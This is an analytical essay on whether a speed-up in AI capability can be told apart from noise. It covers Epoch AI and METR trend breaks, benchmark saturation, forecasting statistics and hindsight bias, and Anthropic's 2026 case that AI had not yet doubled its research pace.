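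The real scores are unevenly spaced. Only six of the 17 record models came before the break, and four of those date from March 2022 or earlier. The record rose by 14.6 points in about three months up to GPT-3.5, then by less than one point in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the rate of 8 points a year before the break averages very fast and very slow growth. The method assumes equal scatter throughout, but the early scores typically lie 4.3 points from the fitted line and the later ones 1.6 points.

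Epoch AI warns that its estimates for pre-2023 models are uncertain, but reports that excluding those models doesn't substantially change the conclusions. This result is only mildly reassuring, because the exclusion leaves just three record models before the break.

The slope ratio also depends on the baseline, so a headline that AI is progressing "twice as fast" means little without the period of comparison. If the rate now rose to 30 points a year, the ratio would be 1.9 relative to the rate since April 2024, 2.8 relative to the single line and 3.6 relative to the rate before April 2024.

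### A bend, or a curve?

Two straight segments are the simplest way to describe a speed-up, but Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations may be more gradual. Extending the second segment forecasts progress at a new constant rate, whereas a curve implies that the rate will keep rising.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight possible shapes for the trend, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. The researchers fitted each shape to the early data, measured its error in predicting later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. They decided in advance that their main test would be the error over the next six months. This test is a better guide for forecasters than fit to past data, because a curve that has only fitted noise will usually predict badly.

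Epoch AI ran the comparison on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. Two separate lines best described the first three, one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved about two to three times as fast, so the break was both a step and a change in slope. But several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on each measure. Epoch AI could not determine the exact growth rate, and the forecasts from these curves differ more the further they are extended.

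WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not trained for such conditions. The index also covers only about a year before reasoning models, too little to rule out a break. Still, the three measures that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically, so developers can easily train models on such tasks by rewarding correct answers. The acceleration may therefore not extend to work that is harder to check.

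Reasoning models are also an uncertain explanation for the break. The essay *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* notes that a two-segment fit to time horizons puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, but the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out that September. Several non-reasoning models are also on the faster trend. Epoch AI's earlier analysis put the break in time horizons in October 2024, with an acceleration of 40%. These two estimates for the same measure are more than half a year apart, so the date of the break is weak evidence about its cause.

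An early sign of this break appeared in METR's original time-horizon report, which noted that the doubling time might have shortened from seven months to between three and five in 2024, though only six models supported this. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* reports that later models confirmed the faster trend, with a doubling time of about three and a half months. With so little evidence at the time of the original report, a forecaster would have been justified in giving the faster trend some weight without relying on it.

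### Do two measures confirm each other?

Both the ECI and time horizons show a speed-up in 2024. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that these may not be independent evidence, because a shared measurement artefact could explain both. Researchers write benchmarks with current models in mind, and developers then train models to do well on benchmarks. If either habit changed in 2024, both measures could have risen faster without an equal gain in general capability.

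One possible artefact, the easy range between 2 and 30 minutes that Fithian identified, is simple to check. In the data Epoch AI used, the horizon rose from 5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 39 minutes for o1 in December 2024, doubling about every seven months. It then rose to 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, doubling about every four months. The faster growth came after models had left the easy range, so correcting for this artefact would make the acceleration look larger. This check doesn't address the broader objection about training for benchmarks.

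### How long must a forecaster wait?

Suppose an index has been rising by 15 points a year and models typically land 1.5 points above or below the trend, close to the 1.6-point scatter in the ECI after April 2024. If the rate then doubles, the index gains an extra 1.25 points a month. New models should be about 2.5 points above the old trend after two months, or 1.7 times the usual scatter, and 7.5 points above it after six months, or five times the scatter.

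A single model that is 2.5 points high two months after a suspected break fits three explanations. The rate may have doubled, there may have been a one-time step of 2.5 points, or the model may simply have landed high. On an unchanged trend, a given model has about a 5% chance of landing that high, but if ten models come out in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is 39%. That score can't separate a step from a slope change, but the next one can:

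| Months after the break | Above old trend after a step | Above old trend after a doubling of the rate | Odds for the doubling if the score matches its prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 2 to 1 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16 to 1 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 10 | About 500 to 1 |

The odds start from equal probabilities for the two explanations and account for scatter in the first score, since the true step might have been smaller or larger than 2.5 points. A second model at four months barely helps, but one at six months gives good evidence. A forecaster could write down in advance that a score near 7.5 points above the old trend at six months would support a slope change, a score near 2.5 would support a step, and a score of 5 would not favor either.

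Smaller changes take longer to detect. If b is the old rate, r is the slope ratio and s is the scatter, the extra progress reaches three times the scatter after 3s/(b(r − 1)) years. In this example, that is 3.6 months for a doubling, 7 months for a slope ratio of 1.5 and a year for a ratio of 1.3. The lower end of Epoch AI's interval for the 2024 break was 1.3. Several generations of models would have come out before such a small change was clear.

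### Release dates and hidden models

The example assumes that each model's date is when the company reached that level of capability, but a company may finish a model months before releasing it. At 15 points a year, a three-month delay puts a model 3.75 points below the trend, or 2.5 times the usual scatter. If the company then releases its next model promptly, the two scores will look like a burst of progress that didn't happen in the laboratory.

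Both of Epoch AI's analyses focus on record scores, which also depend on how many models companies test. The more models they test, the more likely one is to score well by chance. With the scatter in the example, the best of ten equally capable models would score about 2.3 points above their true level on average, compared with 0.8 for the best of two. Going from two such models to ten would therefore add about 1.5 points to the record without any real progress.

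More frequent releases can also make progress look faster by giving recent months more weight in the fit. To check for this, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* repeated its analysis with a daily series, drawn as a straight line from each record to the next, and with only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its high-level conclusions did not change.

Unreleased models are harder to handle. Adding recent internal Anthropic models raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to 1.9, according to thezvi. Including such models makes the estimate more current, but analysts need to date all models consistently. If they dated older models by release and the newest by the end of training, the newest would seem to arrive early, and the trend would bend upwards even if the pace of progress hadn't changed. Outsiders can't fully check such an analysis because Anthropic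 redacted the most important evidence in METR's report as proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

### When the tests become too easy

Saturation hides differences between strong models. On ARC-AGI, a one-percentage-point error in a model's score changes its estimated capability by about 0.2 ECI points at a score of 50%, 1 point at 95%, and almost 5 at 99%. Five points is about four months of progress. Faulty test questions make this worse. Lee notes that about 6.5% of the questions in MMLU contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly, and leading models have scored between 88% and 93% since 2024.

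An index that combines many benchmarks stays useful for longer, but it still loses precision. In Epoch AI's table, Gemini 3 Pro, the best model at the end of 2025, had an ECI of 154 with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. The interval extends further above the estimate than below it, as one would expect if the available tests contained too few questions that the model got wrong. This imprecision is a problem because the most recent models matter most for detecting a break.

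When a benchmark saturates, a percentage score stops rising, but a time horizon estimate becomes extremely uncertain. If a model succeeds on nearly all the longest tasks, the fitted curve of success rate against task length crosses 50% beyond those tasks, at a point that depends on the few remaining failures. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledged that the updated suite still had relatively few tasks the latest models could not do.

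Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14 and a half hours to something like 8 or 20. The estimate's interval, from 5 to 66 hours, covers 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the recent rate. Doubling that rate would have added only one and a half extra doublings in six months. A doubled rate that would be obvious after six months in the example could therefore easily go undetected in a single time horizon estimate.

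The trend is more precise than this suggests, because many errors affect all models alike. If METR had overestimated how long every task takes people by the same percentage, all the horizons would be too long but the doubling time would be unchanged. ErnestScribbler found that counting failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47% without changing the doubling time much. However, he could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it had, long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical person, which could distort the doubling time.

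Longer tasks are the obvious solution, but they are expensive. METR pays people at least $50 an hour, so Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Many programmers would also have to leave their jobs to take part.

METR nevertheless extended its tests, and on 20 November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They concluded that the relevant abilities were also becoming harder to measure. Newsroom America reported that models did worse than people in one of the new tests of judgement, which involved scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models struggled with open-ended tasks.

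The new tests make METR's measurements more relevant to research, but they also make a break harder to detect. If analysts measured older models on one set of tasks and newer models on another, the change of tests could itself alter the measured trend, so they would need to run both groups on the same tasks. Open-ended tasks also have fewer past results, so forecasters can't yet tell whether progress on them has sped up, even if current models do them badly.

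### Testing for rising acceleration

Some forecasters want to know whether the acceleration of AI progress is itself increasing, as one might expect if better AI kept speeding up AI research. *Jolting Technologies* (Orban, 2025) proposes a test for this. The first derivative of capability is the speed of progress, the second is the acceleration, and the third is the rate of change in acceleration, which Orban calls a jolt. The test smooths the scores, fits a curve and checks whether the third derivative stays positive.

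The definition is too broad. For exponential growth, C = e^(kt), the third derivative is k³e^(kt), which is always positive, so a steady exponential counts as a jolt even though Orban presents the two as different. His second measure, C‴C/(C′C″), is more useful here because it equals 1 for any exponential and 3 for a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. A value well above 1 would suggest faster-than-exponential growth.

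Noise is a more serious problem. Estimating a third derivative from four evenly spaced scores means calculating y₄ − 3y₃ + 3y₂ − y₁, which multiplies the scatter by about 4.5, from 1.5 points to 6.7 in the earlier example. With one score every three months, a doubling of the rate would produce a third difference of 3.75 points, then −3.75, then zero. This signal would be brief and smaller than the noise, although the slope change itself would be easy to see by then. Smoothing reduces the noise but also spreads out the change.

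Orban has tested the method only on simulated data and acknowledges that suitable real data do not yet exist. With high noise, it detected 85% of jolts and gave false alarms in 15% of series without one. If 10% of real series contained a jolt, only 39% of the method's alarms would be correct.

### Warning statistics from ecology

Ecologists have tried to detect sudden changes before they begin. A shallow lake may stay clear for years as fertiliser washes into it, and then quickly turn murky. *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) reviews evidence that many systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach such a tipping point, a pattern called critical slowing down.

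Slower recovery from disturbances should be detectable in data even if the average hardly changes. Suppose a share φ of any disturbance remains after one period, so that x(t+1) = φx(t) plus a new random shock. The correlation between successive values, called autocorrelation, then equals φ. The effects of past shocks also accumulate, so the variance of x is the variance of a single shock divided by 1 − φ². It is about 1.3 times the shock variance when φ is 0.5, 2.8 times at 0.8 and 10 times at 0.95. An ecologist can therefore look for rising autocorrelation and variance without knowing exactly where the tipping point is.

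The chain reaction in Yudkowsky's argument behaves similarly, since its chains get longer near the threshold. If AI research had a similar threshold, one might check whether each improvement was leading to more later improvements than before. A list of benchmark scores can't show this because it doesn't include which improvement led to which.

Even in ecology, rising variance and autocorrelation can wrongly suggest that a system is nearing a tipping point. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point but could still collapse by chance. They then selected the runs that had collapsed, just as a researcher might select famous historical collapses. Rising variance and autocorrelation were more common before these collapses than in the runs as a whole. A chance collapse requires an unusually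 long series of random shocks in the same direction, which looks like slow recovery.

It is a mistake to treat the probability that a warning came before a known collapse as the probability that a collapse will follow a warning. AI researchers risk the same mistake if they study only the months before well-known jumps. They also need to examine periods when the same pattern appeared and no jump followed. Howe's models that could not learn to copy served this purpose in the experiments on internal precursors.

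The usual AI capability series don't meet the assumptions behind critical slowing down. The theory describes a system that returns to an equilibrium after a disturbance, but capability scores keep rising and have no equilibrium. An analyst can subtract a trend line and study the residuals, but the result then depends on which line they choose. A series of record scores can't fall, and carrying each record forward until the next one creates autocorrelation by construction.

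There is also far too little data. Splitting Epoch AI's 17 record scores in half leaves about eight in each part, and an autocorrelation estimated from eight scores is typically wrong by about 0.3, the difference between 0.5 and 0.8. The variance is unreliable too. Scores from before the 2024 break were more scattered, partly because Epoch AI had fewer benchmark results for early models. A single training run provides thousands of measurements and might suit these statistics better, but its error also drifts downwards, and changes to settings such as the learning rate can alter its fluctuations even when no new ability is near.

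## How can a forecaster tell ambiguous evidence from clear evidence that was misread?

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before jumps than at other times. Forecasters can use the ratio of these two rates, called the likelihood ratio, to tell ambiguous evidence from misread evidence. If the ratio is near 1, the evidence is ambiguous, however dramatic it looks. If the ratio is high and forecasters treat the sign as unimportant, they have misread it.

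### What a poor reading costs

Suppose a jump follows 10% of periods. A certain sign appears before 60% of jumps, but also in 20% of the periods without one, so its likelihood ratio is 3. The odds of a jump start at 1 to 9, and seeing the sign raises them to 3 to 9, which is a probability of 25%. Now suppose a finer measurement of the same data removes most of the false alarms, so that the sign appears in only 3% of the periods without a jump. The ratio is then 20, and the probability rises to 69%. Over 1,000 periods, the two measurements compare as follows:

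| | Base rate only | Coarse measurement | Fine measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs before the 100 jumps | – | 60 | 60 |
| False alarms in the other 900 periods | – | 180 | 27 |
| Chance of a jump if the sign appears | 10% | 25% | 69% |
| Chance of a jump if it doesn't | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| Average squared error of the forecasts | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.057 |

Compared with always forecasting 10%, the coarse measurement reduces the error by 8% and the fine one by 37%. The difference is the accuracy lost by reading the sign poorly. But the fine measurement doesn't help with the 40 jumps that came without the sign.

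Requiring a second sign raised the ratio for Howe's copying alarm in the trap language from about 1, but it is hard to tell by how much because only ten models there were unable to learn to copy. None of the ten produced a false alarm, but there would be a 5% chance of that result even if the true false-alarm rate were 26%, so the ratio could be as low as about 4.

A surprise doesn't prove that anyone misread the evidence. A forecaster who gives a 25% chance of a jump after seeing the coarse sign has read it correctly, and a jump will still follow a quarter of the time. At a base rate of 10%, a sign needs a likelihood ratio above 9 to make a jump more likely than not, and at 1% it needs a ratio above 99. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a sign's likelihood ratio and still give different probabilities because they started from different base rates.

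The two percentages that make up the ratio are usually hard to find. Fischhoff and Beyth, psychologists who studied how people judge past events, noted that calculating how diagnostic data are requires a well-defined model of the process that produced them. Such models are rare outside the laboratory. In his 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that if we had watched a thousand Earths, we could count how often a computer's victory at Go came about ten years before AGI, but we have only one. Howe could train the same small model many times, which is the closest anyone has come to that kind of repeated observation. Other forecasters have to judge the ratio indirectly.

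### Could a better analysis have separated the hypotheses?

If evidence was misread, a competent analyst could have read it correctly with the data and methods of the time. Todd's mistake about low benchmark scores meets this condition, because log-odds were a standard tool and would have corrected it.

The same evidence can be clear on one question and ambiguous on another. Anyone with access to the GPT-3 models in 2020 could have rescored their arithmetic by edit distance, as Schaeffer and colleagues later did, so evidence that smaller models were improving was already available. But Wei and colleagues could not tell from a finer measure when scores would take off, so the evidence about the timing of the jump was still ambiguous.

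Whether evidence is ambiguous or misread can also depend on when the forecaster sees it. The early evidence of grokking was ambiguous until Nanda and colleagues worked out which frequencies to track, but someone who trained the same kind of network today and ignored those frequencies would be misreading the evidence.

Sometimes even the best analysis leaves the likelihood ratio near 1. Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was weak evidence of an acceleration. It matched what a doubled rate of progress would have produced, but METR's interval was so wide that the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.4, depending on how one treats the interval's lopsided shape. A forecaster who had given an acceleration a 10% chance should have raised this to between 11% and 13%.

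This test is easy to misuse, because an analyst who knows that a jump happened can keep trying measures until one fits. A better analysis is evidence of a misreading only if the same measure also showed no signal when no jump followed.

### Would the sign have looked decisive if nothing had happened?

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) is the classic study of a missed warning. In the autumn of 1941, American codebreakers decoded a message in which Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to report on the ships in Pearl Harbor, area by area. After the attack in December, this looked like preparation for a bombing raid. But Japan was also collecting reports on ships in other ports, and many other signals pointed to attacks elsewhere. Wohlstetter concluded that the Americans had enough relevant signals, but that a mass of irrelevant ones, which she called noise, obscured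 them.

A request for shipping reports was likely whether or not Japan planned to attack Hawaii, so by itself it had a low likelihood ratio. The detail about dividing the harbour into areas may have had a higher one. Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet at Pearl Harbor, later argued that Japan had divided no other American harbour in this way. If he was right, people who treated the message as routine lost information, as the coarse measurement does in the example. But Kimmel was defending his own conduct, and by then he knew which detail to look for.

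Knowing the outcome changes how people judge the evidence. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff tested this with accounts of unfamiliar events, including an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. According to *Hindsight bias*, five groups of students read this account and estimated the probability of four outcomes: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Four of the groups were each told that a different outcome had occurred, so at least three were told something false. The fifth group was not told the outcome.

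People rated whichever outcome they had heard as more probable, whether or not it was true. They also changed their minds about which facts in the account were relevant, and were largely unaware that hearing the outcome had influenced them. In a further experiment, the effect persisted even when Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome.

The change in perceived relevance matters most here because it is a change in the likelihood ratio. Suppose a judge would have said beforehand that a sign appears in 60% of periods before a jump and 20% of other periods. After a jump, the sign seems so clearly connected to it that the judge lowers the second figure to 5%. The ratio rises from 3 to 12, and the judge now thinks forecasters should have given a probability of 57% instead of 25%. A forecaster who said 25% will appear to have missed an obvious warning.

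FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replication studies, lists one successful replication of the experiment, with 890 participants, and two failed ones. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, and it would be wrong to assume that hindsight explains every claim that a sign was clear.

One precaution is to show the earlier data to people who don't know what happened, after removing names and dates and mixing in data from quiet periods. If they can't pick out the periods before jumps, the evidence was probably ambiguous to readers like them. This would be hard with AI data because anyone qualified to read the charts would probably recognise them. Epoch AI's comparison of trend shapes is a partial substitute. The later scores could not affect the fitted curves, but the researchers already knew roughly what had happened when they chose which shapes to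 try.

### Do independent readers agree?

If two competent people read the same data and reach very different conclusions, at least one of them has made a mistake or is missing something. *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) divides such errors into bias, noise and missing information. Bias is a consistent tendency to put probabilities too high or too low. Noise is variation in forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome. Missing information is the gap between the signals a forecaster used and perfect knowledge.

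The paper illustrates these with two tosses of a fair coin, where the forecaster must give the probability that both land heads. The errors below follow from its example:

| Forecaster | Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only the base rate | 25% | 0.188 |
| Sees the first toss | 0% or 50% | 0.125 |
| Sees neither toss and wrongly believes the coin lands heads 60% of the time | 36% | 0.200 |
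| Sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first | 0% or 50% | 0.250 |

A forecaster can make confident, varied forecasts without understanding the evidence. The last forecaster makes the same range of forecasts as the one who sees the first toss, but does worse than someone who looks at nothing.

To estimate the three parts in real forecasts, Satopää and colleagues assume that an event happens if the sum of all relevant signals, past and future, is above zero. Each forecaster has a reading of that sum. Information is the covariance between the reading and the true sum, noise is the rest of the reading's variance, and bias is the difference between the average reading and the average true sum.

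The data came from a tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of people forecast political and economic events, such as whether Serbia would become a candidate to join the European Union by the end of 2011. The organisers put the best 2% of each year's forecasters, whom they called superforecasters, into teams for the next year. These are the estimates for forecasts made 30 days before the answer was known:

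| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias (0 is none) | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information (1 is perfect knowledge) | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise (0 is none) | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Average squared error | 0.19 | 0.08 |

Noise accounted for about three times as much of the variation in untrained individuals' readings as information did, while information accounted for about twice as much as noise in superforecasters' readings. Satopää and colleagues estimate that removing all noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error by roughly half, and that removing bias and supplying the missing information would each cut it by roughly a quarter, though these shares varied between groups.

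The information estimates help distinguish ambiguous evidence from misread evidence. Both groups could read the same news, so the gap between 0.32 and 0.60 gives a rough idea of how much usable information untrained individuals failed to use. The remaining 0.40 is harder to interpret because the model can't separate signals that did not exist yet from any that even superforecasters may have missed.

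Disagreement can also make clear evidence look ambiguous. If forecasts for a jump range from 5% to 60%, an outsider may well think the evidence is inconclusive, but noise in how forecasters read clear evidence could produce the same spread. Training individuals in probabilistic reasoning cut their noise from 0.91 to 0.70 but left their information at 0.34, so they were using the same signals more consistently.

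Combining forecasts also helps. In *Decomposing the effects of crowd-wisdom aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2023) found that simple averaging works almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and extracted more information. Averaging forecasts about AI will therefore cancel out many individual errors, but it won't correct a mistake that most of the forecasters share. Agreement among forecasters is weaker evidence than it seems, because they may be relying on the same information or the same misconception.

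The estimates come from geopolitical questions open for at most 180 days, so the exact proportions may not carry over to AI. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that their noise term may include systematic effects the model leaves out. A forecaster cannot apply the model to a single jump, because separating noise from bias requires forecasts of many events. Each comparison in the study used 87 to 191 questions. A forecaster's record on many smaller AI questions is the best available substitute.

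### Did anyone commit to the reading beforehand?

A written forecast records what its author thought at the time, but one correct forecast doesn't show that the evidence was clear. If 20 commentators each predict a jump in a different one of the next 20 years, and it comes in that period, one of them will be right even if they all guessed. Failed forecasts therefore matter as much as correct ones when judging how clear the evidence was.

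Suppose a forecaster warned before three of the last five jumps. If she also warned in 8 of 80 quiet quarters, her warnings have a likelihood ratio of 6. If she warned in 40 of the 80, the ratio is only 1.2. Readers of an article that mentions only her three successes couldn't tell the two cases apart.

The number of forecasts also matters when judging a failed prediction. Yudkowsky recalls that in 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Someone who says 90% should be wrong one time in ten, so without Fermi's other forecasts, we can't tell whether he misread the evidence or had bad luck.

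In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they achieved it. People had also said such things when flight really was decades away. Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" mostly means the speaker doesn't see how to do it, which is true both long before an invention and shortly before it. If so, the statement has a likelihood ratio near 1 and should hardly affect a forecast. Yudkowsky picked inventions that surprised their inventors, but his explanation doesn't depend on how common such cases are.

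Precise predictions are much more useful for checking early whether a forecaster is reading the evidence well. Yudkowsky once asked a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive achievement that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. Two of them answered. One named putting away dishes without breaking them. The other said that no system would reach 80% to 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what a pronoun refers to. Systems then scored 50% to 60%, but within months a new result reached about 70%. That did not refute the prediction, but everyone could see how close it had come to failing. A claim that AGI is decades away can't be checked this way because it can't fail so soon.

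People may no longer find even an agreed sign convincing once it appears. According to *What is an “AGI fire alarm”?*, many people had proposed success at chess, Go or the Turing test (in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation) as a sign that AGI was close. AI has since passed these milestones, but most people have not concluded that AGI is close. People may be refusing to accept evidence that they had said would convince them.

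Yudkowsky argues, more charitably, that the first impressive tasks AI masters will usually be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. Suppose experts believe that ten tasks require general intelligence, but two of them have a shortcut. AI will probably master those two first, which will be weak evidence about the other eight. Yudkowsky thinks the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the world chess champion mainly showed that chess was easier than it looked. He considered AlphaGo stronger evidence because it used more general methods. A forecaster who names a milestone in advance should therefore also say which methods would make it count.

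### Missing evidence or missing agreement?

People may also fail to act on a sign that many of them have noticed. Yudkowsky's essay opens with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling out questionnaires. Of students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. Of those seated with two actors who pretended not to care, 10% did. In five of eight groups of three real participants, nobody reported it. If each participant had been as likely to report the smoke as a student who was alone, at least one person would have reported it in 98% of groups.

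Yudkowsky's explanation is that people don't want to look panicky. Each person tries to appear calm while checking how the others react, so everyone sees only calm faces. He argues that a fire alarm helps by creating common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows about the possible danger and knows that everyone else knows. The alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke from under a door, but it makes leaving socially acceptable.

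Yudkowsky's essay makes a claim about evidence, that every sign short of AGI will be open to argument, and a claim about behaviour, that there will be no moment when people can express alarm without fear of looking foolish. The claim about behaviour could be true even if the claim about evidence is false. A sign might have a likelihood ratio of 20 and still not produce common knowledge, because each person who understood it would be unsure whether others did. MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, quoted his conclusion in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) that people can either act despite the lack of such a moment or wait until it is too late to help much.

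Grace (2021), in *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that fire alarms don't work this way even for fires, and that people often ignore them. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, participants sitting with actors stayed in the room while an alarm rang. She suspects that alarms help mostly because they alert people who haven't noticed the fire, because they give people something objective to point to, or because someone in authority has told people to leave.

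She also argues that societies often act on ambiguous evidence without a single decisive event. A few scientists worried about damage to the ozone layer and investigated it. In 1976 the US National Academy of Sciences reported strong support for their hypothesis, and several countries then banned some of the chemicals responsible. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, also began with a few people and grew until scientists held a conference on the risks at Asilomar, though some opposed them until the end. On this view, one person raises a concern cautiously, others respond, and alarm builds if the evidence keeps getting stronger.

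A commenter on *Beyond fire alarms* objected that there is very little evidence of people coordinating well before a disaster, and cited the international response to Covid-19. The ozone and DNA cases show that people can act early without an alarm, but not how often they do, because Grace was looking for cases in which people had acted.

The more important disagreement for a forecaster is about what the students in the smoke experiment believed. Yudkowsky assumes that they recognised the danger but were too embarrassed to respond. But when the researchers asked, those who had not reported the smoke said they had decided it wasn't a fire. Some thought it was steam or vapour from the air conditioning, and two suggested a "truth gas" meant to make them answer honestly. The first person in a group also typically took 20 seconds to notice the smoke, compared with under five seconds for someone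 alone. Grace doesn't consider the students' explanations decisive, because someone who wants to avoid looking scared might sincerely convince themselves that there is no danger.

If being around others changes what people believe as well as what they do, a profession's calm is poor evidence that there is nothing to worry about, because researchers who take their cues from each other don't form independent judgments. The best way to distinguish missing evidence from missing agreement is to ask each person privately, before any discussion, for the probability of a capability jump and what they would do at that probability. If the probabilities are high but nobody acts, agreement is missing. If they are low, the evidence may be weak or the whole group may have misread it, and the forecaster has to re-examine the data.

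Private answers can be unreliable too. A survey of 352 AI researchers, published in 2017, asked some of them when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and others when every occupation could be fully automated. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance within 44 years for tasks and 121 years for occupations. Yudkowsky took the gap as a sign that people gave answers that seemed socially desirable. A commenter on his essay pointed out that the second group had first answered questions about particular jobs, and may have felt they had to put full automation later than all of them. Both groups had the same evidence about AI, so on either explanation the 77-year gap came from how the survey asked the question.

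## Was the 2026 acceleration visible in the spring?

The speed-up at Anthropic is a good case for trying to tell ambiguous evidence from misread evidence. Several people published their interpretations in spring 2026, about half a year before METR reported on the company's internal data, so we can compare what they concluded with what they could have known.

### One model above the line

Anthropic began using an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February and announced the model on 7 April. It gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and risks, introduced the AECI, a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that the company used to check whether its progress was speeding up.

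The AECI covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. The company's analysts took the Anthropic models that had set a new record and fitted two lines to their scores, trying a break at each of the three models before Mythos. The slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) ranged from 1.86 to 4.28, and these are the breaks that gave the two extremes:

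| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

With the break at Opus 4.6, the second line covers only two months and ends at a single new model, Mythos, so the ratio depends almost entirely on its score. That score was unusually uncertain because most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos, and Anthropic warned that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could make the model look stronger or weaker.

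The company tested for false alarms by refitting the index at each earlier release, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. If most do, a break at Mythos means little. The system card gives no results from this check, stating only that the earlier trend was steady enough for a real departure to be detectable.

Anthropic concluded that its progress had sped up in the period leading up to Mythos, but wrote that it didn't know whether later models would continue the steeper trend.

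### Anthropic's reasons for not crediting AI

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. The threshold counts only the part of the speed-up that AI causes, so a slope ratio near 2 isn't enough by itself to meet it. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking AI's part fell short of a doubling.

The most direct evidence came from interviews. Anthropic traced the gains it could identify to specific advances by human researchers, who confirmed that the AI models of the time had not helped significantly. The company admitted that it could disclose less about this argument than about its others because the details were secret. Researchers' own accounts are also a weak measure of AI's contribution, particularly if the help was spread over many small tasks. But METR later reached a partly similar view, concluding in a passage that thezvi quotes that causes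 other than AI probably played a large role in the acceleration of late 2025.

Anthropic also argued that the measurement is backward-looking. If AI sped up the work on Mythos, earlier models must have done it, and the trend up to Mythos can't show what Mythos itself will contribute. This is correct but not reassuring, because if Mythos had begun to double the pace of research in February, the AECI would have shown this only once later models arrived.

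The third argument was about productivity. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is the geometric mean of widely varying answers to an informal, optional poll. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, so progress speeds up by less than productivity does. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would require about a 40-fold gain in productivity, roughly ten times the uplift it observed.

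A simple formula for this is s = u^e, where u is the gain in productivity, s is the resulting gain in the speed of progress, and e is the elasticity, which sets how strongly s responds to u. If a 40-fold gain in productivity doubles the speed, e is about 0.19, and a fourfold gain makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead estimated that a fourfold gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. This makes e about 0.40, and doubling the speed would then take less than a sixfold gain in staff productivity. The system card doesn't give Anthropic's figure for the elasticity, so readers couldn't tell why the two estimates differed so much.

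Finally, Anthropic reported that employees had said several times in the first weeks of use that Mythos had made a major research contribution on its own. When the company followed up, it found that each contribution was real but smaller than, or different from, what people had first thought. In some cases Mythos had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledged some selection bias, since it investigated only the positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed. Independent contributions were also the wrong thing to measure, because AI could speed up research a great deal by carrying out people's plans. Anthropic staff later told METR that most of the acceleration came from this kind of assistance.

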